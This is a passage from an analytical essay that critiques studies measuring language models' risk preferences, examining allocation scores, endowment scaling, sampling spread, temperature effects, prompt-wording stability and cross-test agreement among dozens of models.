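For every $100 in the fund, she can expect gains of $12.59 and losses of $3.51 over a year. These are averages over all years, counting losing years as zero gain and winning years as zero loss. The gains are more than three times the losses, so the fund is attractive even when she counts the losses double. Over a month, the expected gains are $2.47 and the expected losses are $1.71, so the doubled losses outweigh the gains. Her best choice is to put everything into the fund if she looks at her account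 only after a year, but about 4% if she looks after a month. That is little enough for the bond's interest to cover most of the fund's losses.

Her score would be 10 in one case and 0.4 in the other. Merton's formula would convert the first score to a gamma of at most 1.5 and the second to a gamma of nearly 40, although her tastes are the same in both cases. The example is extreme because she cares only about gains and losses, but Gneezy and Potters found an effect in the same direction in the laboratory, where subjects took less risk when they evaluated their returns more often.

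A researcher could use this difference to learn what kind of risk aversion, if any, a model has by giving it two prompts. One would give yearly returns and ask about investing for a year, and the other would give the equivalent monthly returns and ask about investing for a month. A model with a constant gamma should give the same score both times, whereas a loss-averse model should give a lower score for the month. The existing prompt mixes the two periods, so nobody can tell which problem the models solved. A model that divided the standard deviation by twelve, the conversion error described earlier, would answer 10 for any gamma up to 18.

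### Raising the stakes

If gamma is constant, the size of the endowment shouldn't matter either. The formula contains no term for wealth, so an investor who puts $50 of $100 into the fund should put in $500 of $1,000. An investor with constant *absolute* risk aversion, by contrast, dislikes a gamble over a given number of dollars equally whether she is rich or poor. Elm Wealth shows that the share she invests is inversely proportional to her wealth. She would put $50 into the fund with either endowment, so her score would drop from 5 with $100 to 0.5 with $1,000.

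Ouyang and colleagues raised the endowment in the allocation task from $100 to $1,000 and $10,000. They ranked the 50 models by average score at each endowment and measured how well the ranking at $100 predicted the other two. The R-squared, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.73 at $1,000 and 0.95 at $10,000. They conclude that the scores reflect inherent characteristics of the models and that models can be "reliable predictors of investment behavior across scales".

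The agreement may be high because the models ignore the endowment. The endowment is the only thing in the prompt that changes, and the answer is always a number from 0 to 10, so a model that ignores the endowment will give the same score at all three levels. An investor with a constant gamma will do the same, so the test cannot distinguish a consistent attitude to risk from inattention to the amount. The 0.95 result is good evidence that the answers are repeatable, but weak evidence that the models took a hundredfold increase in the stakes into account and kept the same attitude to risk.

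Rankings also don't show changes that all models share. If every model had scored three points lower at $10,000, the ranking would be unchanged and the R-squared would be 1. Holt and Laury found this kind of change in people when they paid the larger sums in cash.

The ranking at $1,000 also agrees less well with the baseline than the ranking at $10,000 does, which is odd. If models responded gradually to larger sums, the $1,000 ranking should be closer to the baseline. Many of the average scores are close together, so small random differences can reorder the models, but these should affect both comparisons about equally. Perhaps some models reacted to the particular wording or number in the $1,000 prompt rather than to the stakes.

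Larger stakes change more in the other tasks, which makes them a useful comparison. In the Gneezy-Potters task, the model answers in dollars, so it must account for the endowment to answer consistently. The R-squared was only 0.46 with ten times the endowment and 0.51 with a hundred times. In the Eckel-Grossman task, the model answers with a letter, but larger stakes change the payoffs of all six options. The R-squared values there were 0.64 and 0.45, respectively. Agreement is therefore highest in the task where a model can most easily ignore the stakes, but this is only suggestive because the tasks also differ in other ways.

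The contrast also appears within single models. Ouyang and colleagues report the level of the answers as well as the ranking for Mistral and its four fine-tuned variants. The table gives the allocation scores and the percentage of the endowment that each version bet in the Gneezy-Potters task.

| Version of Mistral | Allocation score at $100 / $1,000 / $10,000 | Share bet at $10 / $100 / $1,000 |
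|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.84 / 5.72 / 5.84 | 57% / 59% / 59% |
| Tuned to be harmless | 5.40 / 5.51 / 5.62 | 36% / 39% / 32% |
| Tuned to be helpful | 6.92 / 7.00 / 7.00 | 47% / 49% / 57% |
| Tuned to be honest | 6.26 / 6.33 / 6.56 | 38% / 53% / 54% |
| Tuned to be all three | 3.49 / 3.74 / 3.70 | 11% / 0% / 0% |

No allocation score moves by more than 0.3 points, or three percentage points of the endowment, so these five models pass a stricter test than the comparison of rankings. When they answer in dollars, the original model's bet is still steady, but the honest variant raises its bet by about 16 percentage points and the variant with all three kinds of tuning stops betting. If these models have a constant gamma, it is hard to see why it would be constant in only one of the two tasks.

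The 2024 draft has more extreme cases. All 30 models answered in dollars, with endowments of $10, $100 and $500. The R-squared values between rankings were 0.53 and 0.55.

| Model | Staked of $10 | Staked of $100 | Staked of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-70b-chat | $0.71 (7%) | $50.00 (50%) | $6.17 (1%) |
| oasst-sft-1-pythia-12b | $1.04 (10%) | $100.00 (100%) | $201.10 (40%) |
| baichuan-vicuna-7b | $10.00 (100%) | $100.00 (100%) | $240.00 (48%) |
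| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $4.87 (49%) | $22.63 (23%) | $160.00 (32%) |
| GPT-4 | $4.75 (48%) | $50.00 (50%) | $236.08 (47%) |
| Average of all 30 models | 45% | 46% | 42% |

The average share barely changes with the endowment, which Ouyang and colleagues take as a sign of stable preferences. But llama-2-70b-chat's share goes from 7% at $10 to 50% at $100 and then to 1% at $500, and no standard theory of risk aversion predicts a rise followed by a collapse. It would be one of the most cautious models in the sample at $10 and $500, but unremarkable at $100. GPT-4 is far more consistent.

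The contrast is weaker for two reasons. First, the researchers replaced refusals with the model's average answer, and llama-2-70b-chat refused 165 of 180 direct questions about its attitude to risk. If it refused bets as often, each of its three averages is based on only a few answers. Second, the bet had an expected gain of zero, so a risk-neutral agent could stake 7% one day and 50% the next without being inconsistent. The second reason doesn't apply to the 2025 version of the task, which had different odds and about the same level of agreement between rankings.

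Dollar answers can also mislead, since a model may favor round numbers or make arithmetic mistakes. A better test would keep the fund and the bond but ask for a score half the time and a dollar amount the other half. If a model answers 6 at every endowment and also invests $60, $600 and $6,000, it has taken the endowment into account and kept the share constant. If it answers 6 every time but its dollar amounts imply shares of 60%, 25% and 90%, its score is steady because of the answer scale.

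## The mean and spread of repeated answers

Ouyang and colleagues report each model's average allocation score with the standard deviation of its 100 answers in brackets, so GPT-4o's result is 6.71 (0.56). This standard deviation, the sampling spread, measures how much one model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly, whereas in a survey of 100 people it would measure how much people differ from one another. Nearly all of the variation in a model's answers comes from the random draw of tokens.

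### What a hundred answers estimate

Suppose that a model, at a temperature of 1, answers 5 with a probability of 10%, 6 with 30% and 7 with 60%. Its mean score is

0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.50

and its spread is 0.67. With 100 answers, a researcher who can't see the probabilities will usually get a mean within 0.1 of the true one.

The mean and the spread both depend on the temperature. Halving it changes the probabilities to about 2, 20 and 78%, which raises the mean to 6.76 and lowers the spread to 0.47. At a temperature of zero, the model answers 7 every time. The parameters and the prompt are the same throughout, but the gamma implied by Merton's formula falls from 2.3 to 2.1.

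A lower temperature moves the mean towards the most probable answer, which can be above or below the original mean. Lowering the temperature can therefore change which of two models looks more cautious. For example, a second model might answer 6 with a probability of 60% and 8 with a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 1, its mean is 6.80, higher than the first model's 6.50. At 0.5, its mean is 6.62, lower than the first model's 6.76. At zero, the second model answers 6 and the first answers 7.

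Ouyang and colleagues kept each model's default temperature, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two models may come from their temperature settings. Using the same temperature for every model would not fully solve the problem. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, kept the defaults because a given temperature affects different models differently, and because the defaults are what users get. Researchers also can't always choose the temperature. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, note that OpenAI's o4-mini does not accept a temperature setting.

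When the spread is a problem, asking more times is better than lowering the temperature. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that lowering the temperature shifts the expected mean, while averaging over more answers does not.

Temperature distorts the measurement less when the model chooses between two options, as in the portfolio questions of Buchanan and Foster. In these choices, it scales the model's sensitivity to return and its sensitivity to risk by the same factor. Their measure of risk aversion, β, is the ratio of the two, so the temperature cancels out, which it does not do in the average of a 0-to-10 score.

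### The scores of 50 models

The 50 mean scores range from 1.93 to 9.00, and 39 lie between 5 and 8. Nine are below 5, and only RakutenAI-7B-chat and sea-lion-7b-instruct score 8 or higher. The median spread is about one point. Nearly all the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are not a guide to current systems.

The table shows some contrasting cases. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of 100 answers and the average of infinitely many. It equals the spread divided by ten, the square root of the number of answers. The last column is explained below.

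| Model | Mean | Spread | Standard error | Largest possible spread at this mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-MopeyMule | 1.93 | 1.61 | 0.16 | 3.95 |
| gemma2-27b-it | 2.42 | 2.92 | 0.29 | 4.28 |
| gpt-4o | 6.71 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 4.70 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet | 6.87 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 4.64 |
| gemini-1.5-pro | 7.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.58 |
| SmolLM-360M-Instruct | 7.01 | 3.50 | 0.35 | 4.58 |
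| sea-lion-7b-instruct | 9.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and SmolLM-360M, a very small model, have nearly the same mean. Gemini answered 7 every time. SmolLM's answers had a larger spread than the 3.16 expected from picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random. Merton's formula gives both models a gamma of 2.1, but that number is hard to interpret for SmolLM.

Gemma2-27b-it's mean answer is that of a very cautious investor, but its spread is larger than its mean, so the mean is a poor prediction of its next answer. For example, a model that answered 0 in 60 conversations and 6 in the other 40 would have a mean of 2.4 and a spread of about 2.9, but would never give an answer close to 2. Other mixtures of answers would produce the same mean and spread.

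The reported means and spreads imply that about half of the variance across all 5,000 answers comes from differences between the models' averages, and half from differences among answers of the same model. Comparing single answers from two models therefore gives little information about which is bolder. Averaging over 100 answers per model reduces the noise from variation among a model's own answers to about 1% of the variance in the mean scores. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models ten versions of a creativity task 100 times each, and found that repetition accounted for a smaller but still substantial share of the variance, 11% for the originality of the ideas and 34% for the number of ideas a model produced.

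Even 100 answers are too few to rank the models reliably, because many of the means are close together. A gap between two means is hard to attribute to chance if it exceeds about twice its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two means' squared standard errors. GPT-4o mini scored 6.91 (0.32), 0.20 more than GPT-4o. The standard error of that gap is about 0.06, so the difference is very probably real for this prompt and these settings. GPT-4o mini's lead of 0.04 over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be chance. When all 50 models are ordered by mean score, only 3 of the 49 gaps between neighbours exceed twice their standard error. Models several places apart usually do differ, so the ranking shows broad groups but not exact positions.

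### Reading a spread

Because the scale ends at 0 and 10, the spread has an upper limit that depends on the mean. For any answer x between 0 and 10, x² is at most 10x. The average of the squared answers is therefore at most 10m, where m is the mean. The variance is that average minus m², so it can't exceed 10m − m², and

largest possible spread = √(m(10 − m))

The limit on the standard deviation is 5 when the mean is 5, and 3 when the mean is 9. A model reaches it only if every answer is either 0 or 10.

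If all answers are whole numbers, the spread also has a lower limit. For a mean of 6.87, the smallest possible spread is 0.34, which comes from 87 sevens and 13 sixes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had this mean and spread, so if it answered in whole numbers, these must have been its answers. The same reasoning gives 79 sevens and 21 sixes for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had a mean of 6.79 and a spread of 0.41. The mean and spread nearly determine the full set of answers when the spread is close to either limit, but very different sets can share the same mean and spread when it is farther from both.

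The most striking case near the upper limit comes from the Gneezy-Potters task, in which the models could bet any part of $10. OpenAI's o1-preview bet $4.10 on average, with a spread of 4.85, when the largest possible spread is 4.92. It must have bet everything about 40% of the time and nothing in most of the other trials. At most three or four bets could have been near $5, so the model almost never made a moderate bet, even though its average looks like moderate caution. The result for o1-mini is nearly as extreme, with an average bet of $5.74 and a spread of 4.76.

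The reason may be that the prompt doesn't say whether the winnings include the stake. A risk-neutral agent should bet everything if the winnings exclude the stake and nothing if they include it. Both o1 models reason before they answer, so they may have chosen different readings in different conversations and maximised the expected payoff each time. This is an inference from two numbers per model. Running the prompt with each reading spelled out would test it. If the inference is right, each version should give a spread close to zero, and the spread of 4.85 would reflect the ambiguous wording rather than uncertainty about risk.

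### Errors that the spreads reveal

The limits can also expose mistakes in the data. In the Gneezy-Potters task, yi-6b-chat has a mean of 7.48 and a spread of 6.46. With that mean, bets between $0 and $10 cannot have a spread above about 4.4, so some of the recorded bets must lie outside the permitted range. The same is true of chatglm2-6b, which has a mean of 8.61 and a spread of 3.96, above its limit of about 3.5. Perhaps the models bet more money than they had, or perhaps the software that collected the answers picked up another number from a longer reply, such as the 67 in "67% chance". Either way, the means are unreliable, including that of chatglm2-6b, which Ouyang and colleagues use as an example of a risk-loving model.

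The Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters have identical means and spreads in three tasks. Both score 6.15 (2.22) on the self-rating, 3.36 (2.88) in the Gneezy-Potters task and 4.24 (1.64) in the Eckel-Grossman task. With answers this scattered, a match on all six numbers is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone probably copied one model's results into the other's row, or ran the same model twice. The allocation scores differ, at 7.67 (0.77) and 6.16 (0.55), so the error may not affect that column.

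A reported spread can also be impossibly small. In the Eckel-Grossman task, where options A to F count as 1 to 6, Baichuan-13B-Chat has a mean of 5.42 and a spread of 0.22, but whole-number answers with that mean must have a spread of at least 0.49. Replacing refusals with the average answer would explain the discrepancy. Ouyang and colleagues did this in the Gneezy-Potters task, and if they also did it here, at most about 20 of the 100 answers can be genuine. For example, 11 choices of E, 8 of F and 81 replaced refusals would produce the reported mean and spread.

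Replacing refusals with the average answer narrows the spread because each added value equals the mean. If a share f of the answers is genuine, the recorded spread is √f times the real one. Suppose a model answers 25 times out of 100, with a spread of 2. The recorded spread is then 1, which gives a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. The correct figure is 2/√25 = 0.4, four times as large. The mean may also mislead, since a model might refuse more often when its answer would have been cautious. It is better to leave refusals out of the average and report how many there were.

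All 50 rows for the allocation task respect both limits. They could still be wrong, since most errors would not break a limit. Ouyang and colleagues could remove most of the guesswork by publishing how often each model gave each answer.

### What repetition cannot reduce

The standard error doesn't include the effect of the prompt's wording. If GPT-4o answered the same prompt infinitely many times, its average would very probably be between 6.6 and 6.8, but the average might have been 5.5 or 7.5 if the prompt had said "stock fund" instead of "risky asset".

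Suppose that a researcher wants a model's average score over all reasonable wordings of the question. Let w be the standard deviation of the model's mean score from one wording to another, and s the sampling spread. With W randomly chosen wordings and R answers to each, the standard error is

√(w²/W + s²/(WR))

More repetitions shrink only the second term. The table uses a sampling spread of 1, which is typical of the 50 models, and an invented wording effect of 0.8.

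| Design | Answers needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 answers | 100 | 0.81 |
| 1 wording, 10,000 answers | 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 20 wordings, 5 answers each | 100 | 0.20 |
| 50 wordings, 2 answers each | 100 | 0.15 |
| 100 wordings, 1 answer each | 100 | 0.13 |

Zhou and colleagues applied the same reasoning to coding tests, with problems in place of wordings. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14%. Treating all 495 runs as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking were statistically indistinguishable. They still recommend two or three runs per problem, because a single run can't separate variation between runs from variation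 between problems. For the allocation task, these results favour something like the design with 50 wordings.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows by simulation that ordinary 95% confidence intervals can contain the true value less often as the number of test items grows. These intervals ignored the choice of prompt and of the model that grades the answers. Adding items made them narrower but left them centred on the result of one arbitrary set-up.

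The size of the wording effect depends on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found that accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. Haase and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. However, some of their prompts explicitly asked for originality, so the 36% is not due to wording alone. The allocation task resembles MMLU in asking for a very short answer, but it has no correct answer to keep a model's responses consistent. Researchers therefore have to measure its wording effect directly.

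Wang compared many pairs of models on standard tests and found that the noise from repeated answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so repetition was well worthwhile. This result differs from that of Zhou and colleagues because Wang compared two models on the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of its effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other.

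Similarly, if the phrase "risky asset" lowers every model's score by one point, the differences between models should not change. Ouyang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, so its wording should distort their comparisons between models less than the individual scores. But a phrase that affects some models more than others would still distort the comparisons. Haase and colleagues found that such uneven effects accounted for another 12% of the variance in originality.

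### A spread of zero

Four models gave the same allocation score 100 times in a row. Such consistency in a model can have several causes other than the firm conviction it would suggest in a person.

One possible explanation for a spread of zero is that the software never drew at random. Qwen1.5-14b-chat, RakutenAI-7B-chat and sea-lion-7b-instruct have a spread of zero in all four tasks with a numerical score, and Qwen bet $6.67 every time in the Gneezy-Potters task. In the software library that Ouyang and colleagues used for the open models, the "do_sample" setting turns random drawing on or off. When it is off, the software always picks the most probable token, so 100 repetitions contain no more information than one. That would explain all three models' results, although the evidence is only circumstantial. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) deliberately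 turned the setting off in its tests of two open models, so identical prompts should have produced identical answers whatever the models' probabilities were.

Messing notes that this kind of setting hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. A model that gives 7 a probability of 51% and 3 a probability of 49% will answer 7 every time. Haase and colleagues point out that even then the answers may not be perfectly repeatable, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders and the rounding errors can change the answer when two probabilities are close.

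A low temperature has a similar effect. Suppose a model assigns 80% to 7 and 20% to 6 at a temperature of 1. At 0.3, the lowest default among the open models, the probability of 7 rises to 99%. More than a third of runs of 100 answers would then contain only sevens.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's bets in the Gneezy-Potters task varied, so its answers were evidently sampled at random. Its probability of giving a score of 7 must have been very high for all 100 answers to be the same. But a model with a 3% chance of giving some other answer would still produce 100 identical answers about one time in 20, so the standard error of 0.00 is slightly too low.

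Even without a preference, a model can give one answer with almost 100% probability because of a bias unrelated to risk. Buchanan and Foster gave their twelve models pairs of identical portfolios labelled A and B. Several models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, put at least 99% of the probability on one of the two letters. In repeated trials, their choices would look as consistent as Gemini's sevens. Buchanan and Foster argue that this is harmless in practice, since the portfolio is the same either way, and the bias matters much less when the options differ clearly.

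Low spreads are now common among the leading models. Mikaelson and colleagues measured certainty equivalents at a temperature of 1 for a gamble worth an average of 10 tokens, the currency of an imaginary game. The spread was below 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. If these models' answers vary as little in the allocation task, asking each model the same question 100 times would be largely a waste, and researchers could spend the money on testing different wordings and figures instead.

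### Reading the probabilities directly

A researcher who runs an open model on their own hardware can skip the sampling, because they can record the probability of each possible next token. In the invented example, a single run would give probabilities of 10, 30 and 60%, and the researcher could calculate the mean of 6.50 and the spread of 0.67 exactly. They could also calculate the results for any other temperature without running the model again.

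Buchanan and Foster did this for the seven open models in their study. They recorded the raw scores, called logits, that the software turns into probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

where uᵢ is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. They prove that this is the same as adding random noise of size T to each logit and picking the highest total. Economists have used the same model for human choices since the 1970s, with u as the value of an option, but they have to infer u from what people choose. In an open model, it is there to be read. Whether it measures value is another matter, as the identical portfolios show.

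The probabilities also reveal differences that don't appear in the answers. Two models might both answer 7 a hundred times, one with a probability of 98% and the other with 99.99%. For this reason, *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* uses the probability of choosing the risky asset as a graded measure. A change to the model might lower that probability from 95% to 70%, a large effect, without changing the most probable answer.

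On a 0-to-10 scale, the probability of the first token may cover more than one answer. Some models split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" includes both 1 and 10. Similarly, "6" may be the start of "6.5". The researcher then needs a second step to see how the probability divides between the answers. Some of the probability may also fall on tokens that are not answers. In Buchanan and Foster's test, Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of it outside the permitted letters. A researcher who rescales the rest to 100% should report how much was missing, as with refusals.

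The method is often unavailable for the leading commercial models. Some companies reveal the probabilities of the first token, but many do not, so Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the preferences of most of the commercial models they tested from repeated answers. Models that reason before they answer pose a more basic problem, because the probabilities of the final number depend on reasoning that varies from run to run. A researcher has to run such a model many times, even with full access to its probabilities.

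## Agreement across wordings and with other tests of risk attitude

An attitude to risk should not depend on whether a question lists the safe option first or second, and it should appear in more than one test. Someone who refuses every small bet and then puts all her savings into shares is hard to describe as either cautious or bold. A model's allocation score is weak evidence of a preference if it falls from 6 to 3 when a researcher rephrases the prompt, or if the same model bets recklessly in another task.

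### Which changes should matter

Mikaelson and colleagues call a model stable if its choices stay the same despite small changes to a task, such as a new phrasing, and consistent if they stay the same despite larger ones, such as a new setting or a new recipient of the money. They consider stability desirable in nearly all cases, but consistency only in some. A model that manages one person's retirement savings and another's poker money has good reason to be more careful with the savings. But the more a model adapts to its setting, the less a test in one setting reveals about its behaviour in another.

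They also borrow psychologists' distinction between two kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same test, which for a model means a small sampling spread. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different versions of a test meant to measure the same thing, which for a model means wording stability.

### Rewording a simple gamble

To measure both kinds, Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and the models faced each of the eleven choices 50 times. The researchers then fitted a curve to how often the models chose each sure amount over the gamble. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

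The researchers repeated this with many versions of the prompt. For the structural variants, they kept the facts but changed the wording, for instance by using legal language, imitating a game-show host or film noir, or replacing "50%" with "5 in 10 times". The paper reports 37 of these, but its appendix lists only 31, including the original. For the semantic variants, also 31 counting the original, they added a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer." They also varied the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time.

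The table gives the results in tokens. The first column shows the sampling spread, and the others show the largest gap between certainty equivalents. For the structural and semantic variants, the gap covers only the 80% of results that lie closest together. Lower numbers mean a more stable model.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Structural variants | Semantic variants | Order of options | Together or one at a time | Answer format |
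|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |

Opus 5 is the only one of the four models whose answers depend much on the wording. Reversing the order of the two options changes its certainty equivalent by almost one token, on a gamble worth ten. These results contradict the paper's text, which describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models".

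Some of the model's sensitivity to added sentences may be reasonable. One sentence says that tokens convert to computing credits, and another that a charity will receive a donation in proportion to them. Both change what a token is worth, so even an agent with a steady attitude to risk could respond to them. Two of the structural variants also instruct the model to maximise tokens, which is more than a rephrasing. The effect of option order can't be justified in these ways.

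The zeros also need careful interpretation because the sure amounts rise in steps of one token. A model that always chooses the gamble over 9 sure tokens and 10 sure tokens over the gamble gets a certainty equivalent of 9.5. Any agent whose true value lies between 9 and 10 will make the same choices, a range that covers gammas from 0 to about 0.13. A zero therefore means that no variant moved the model's switching point by a full step, and smaller shifts would not be detected.

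Repetition also helps little for Opus 5. If its certainty equivalents follow a bell curve, the closest 80% span about 2.6 standard deviations, so the standard deviation across structural variants is about 0.34 tokens, close to its sampling spread of 0.31. Repeating the task 50 times reduces the effect of the sampling spread to 0.04 tokens but leaves the effect of the wording at 0.34.

### Stability through arithmetic

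Mikaelson and colleagues ran a smaller set of variations on fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Newer models were generally more stable, as were larger models within a generation. Newer models were also closer to risk-neutral. The full-size model's certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is as close to neutral as the one-token steps allow. The smaller models changed less steadily. The mini version rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in GPT-4.1, while the nano version fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

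The researchers suspect that the two trends have one cause. A model that multiplies the payoffs by their probabilities and picks the option with the larger result will give the same answer whether the prompt is written in legal language or in the style of film noir. In that case, its consistency comes from arithmetic and isn't evidence of a stable attitude to risk. Results from older models fit this explanation, because those models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt made the calculation easier by showing the options together or asking for reasoning.

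Models can also give stable answers without calculating expected value. In some scenarios, a bad outcome triggers a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models were cautious in these scenarios and hardly changed their answers when the researchers varied the prompt. The certainty equivalent moved by 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale where 0 is the gamble's worst outcome and 1 is its best. It moved by 0.15 to 0.24 in scenarios where models were equally cautious but the bad outcome was only less revenue or fewer trips. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model's answers are stable when the scenario leaves it with one obvious rule to follow, whatever that rule is.

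This weakens the argument that stable answers are evidence of a preference. A preference would produce stable answers, but so would a rule that the model applies only to this kind of problem. Telling the two apart requires testing the model on a different kind of problem.

### New stakes, recipients and settings

In one such test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. An agent with a constant gamma would give up the same percentage of expected value at every stake. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, came close, staying within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The leading models gave up a larger percentage at $10 million than at $10. It rose from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5.

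For Sonnet 5, that is a rise in gamma from about 0.75 to 1.9. Under Merton's formula, these values imply allocation scores of 10 and 8, respectively. Unlike the endowment in the allocation task, these stakes are hard for a model to ignore.

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. Five of nine models responded to this change, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a person. Kimi K3's fell from 9.60 for itself to 7.76 for a person. This inconsistency is reasonable, since most people dislike risk and a model arguably should be more careful when acting for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was 9.50 for all three recipients.

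In a further test, the prompt tied the tokens to money for a person, extra computing power for an AI, or stronger steering of an AI's future answers towards helpfulness. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards caution. Opus 5 became more cautious by half a token when its own tokens determined its computing power, and by a full token when they determined the steering. GPT-5.6 Sol again did not react.

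The last tests were thirteen realistic scenarios, on subjects from crop varieties to the model's own autonomy. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most of them. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six, meaning that it gave up more than 20% of the expected value for certainty. In the autonomy scenario, it chose a guarantee of making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over an even chance of making 80 or 10. It explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that explanation is accurate, the choice is not evidence about its attitude to risk, because it had no reason to gamble for more independence.

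Even the models that usually relied on arithmetic were cautious in one scenario, the one most like the allocation task. A pension fund manager must choose between a fund with a certain return (5.5% a year in one version) and one that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were both strongly risk-averse here, and would have accepted a certain return below 5.6% instead of a gamble that averages 7%. For an investor who cares about her wealth after ten years, that implies a gamma of at least 2.2 and an allocation score of at most 7. In the token gamble, GPT-5.6 Sol's gamma was between 0 and 0.13, which implies a score of 10.

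Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the training data contain plenty of specific advice about investing, and that the story of a teachers' pension fund involves duties that a bare gamble does not. The allocation prompt doesn't mention teachers, but its familiar assets could lead a model to draw on the same advice. If so, the scores would not apply to gambles on other subjects.

Older models were more sensitive to the setting in general. The researchers first estimated how each model responds to bare numbers, then counted how many of 21 conditions moved it away from that baseline. The count was 10 for GPT-4o, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at most one for each of their successors. GPT-4o is also among the 50 models with an allocation score, so its score of 6.71 is a poor guide to what it would do in another setting.

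Two other AI models classified 13,538 written explanations of choices that went against expected value. Most of the tested models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these explanations, and it was rarely wrong, so inability to calculate was not the reason for these choices. The older models more often chose against their own calculation because of the story. Among choices that followed expected value, the share of explanations that never engaged with the story rose from 35% in the older GPT model to 93% in the newer one.

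### Fifty models on four tests

Ouyang and colleagues write that each of their 50 models has a "remarkably stable" risk persona and makes consistent decisions across tasks. Their published averages allow a direct check. If each model has one attitude to risk, the models that put the most into the index fund should also bet the most in the Gneezy-Potters task, pick the riskiest gambles in the Eckel-Grossman task and rate themselves as most willing to take risks.

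The table shows how closely the rankings agree. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The correlations are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

| | Self-rating | Gneezy-Potters | Eckel-Grossman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation score | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Self-rating | | 0.20 | 0.12 |
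| Gneezy-Potters | | | −0.09 |

With 50 models, chance will often produce a correlation of up to about 0.28, and only the correlation between the allocation score and the self-rating exceeds that. These are also the only two tests that ask for a number from 0 to 10, so a model that tends to answer 7 on any such scale would raise the correlation without having a risk preference. The pattern is stronger among the 13 commercial models, where the allocation score correlates at 0.59 with the self-rating, −0.07 with the Gneezy-Potters bet and −0.11 with the Eckel-Grossman choice. Small, erratic models are therefore not the only reason for the low agreement.

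Individual models show how far apart the tests can be. The Eckel-Grossman averages run from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest).

| Model | Calls itself | Self-rating | Bet out of $10 | Eckel-Grossman | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma2-9b-it | risk-averse (100%) | 6.44 | 0.00 | 2.91 | 6.97 |
| RakutenAI-7B-chat | risk-neutral (100%) | 7.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet | risk-neutral (88%) | 5.30 | 9.56 | 2.71 | 6.87 |
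| chatglm-6b | risk-neutral (86%) | 6.64 | 5.15 | 1.00 | 7.40 |
| gemma-7b-it | risk-averse (89%) | 5.93 | 3.16 | 6.00 | 4.52 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | risk-averse (100%) | 0.00 | 5.90 | 3.75 | 5.90 |
| sea-lion-7b-instruct | risk-loving (100%) | 7.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |

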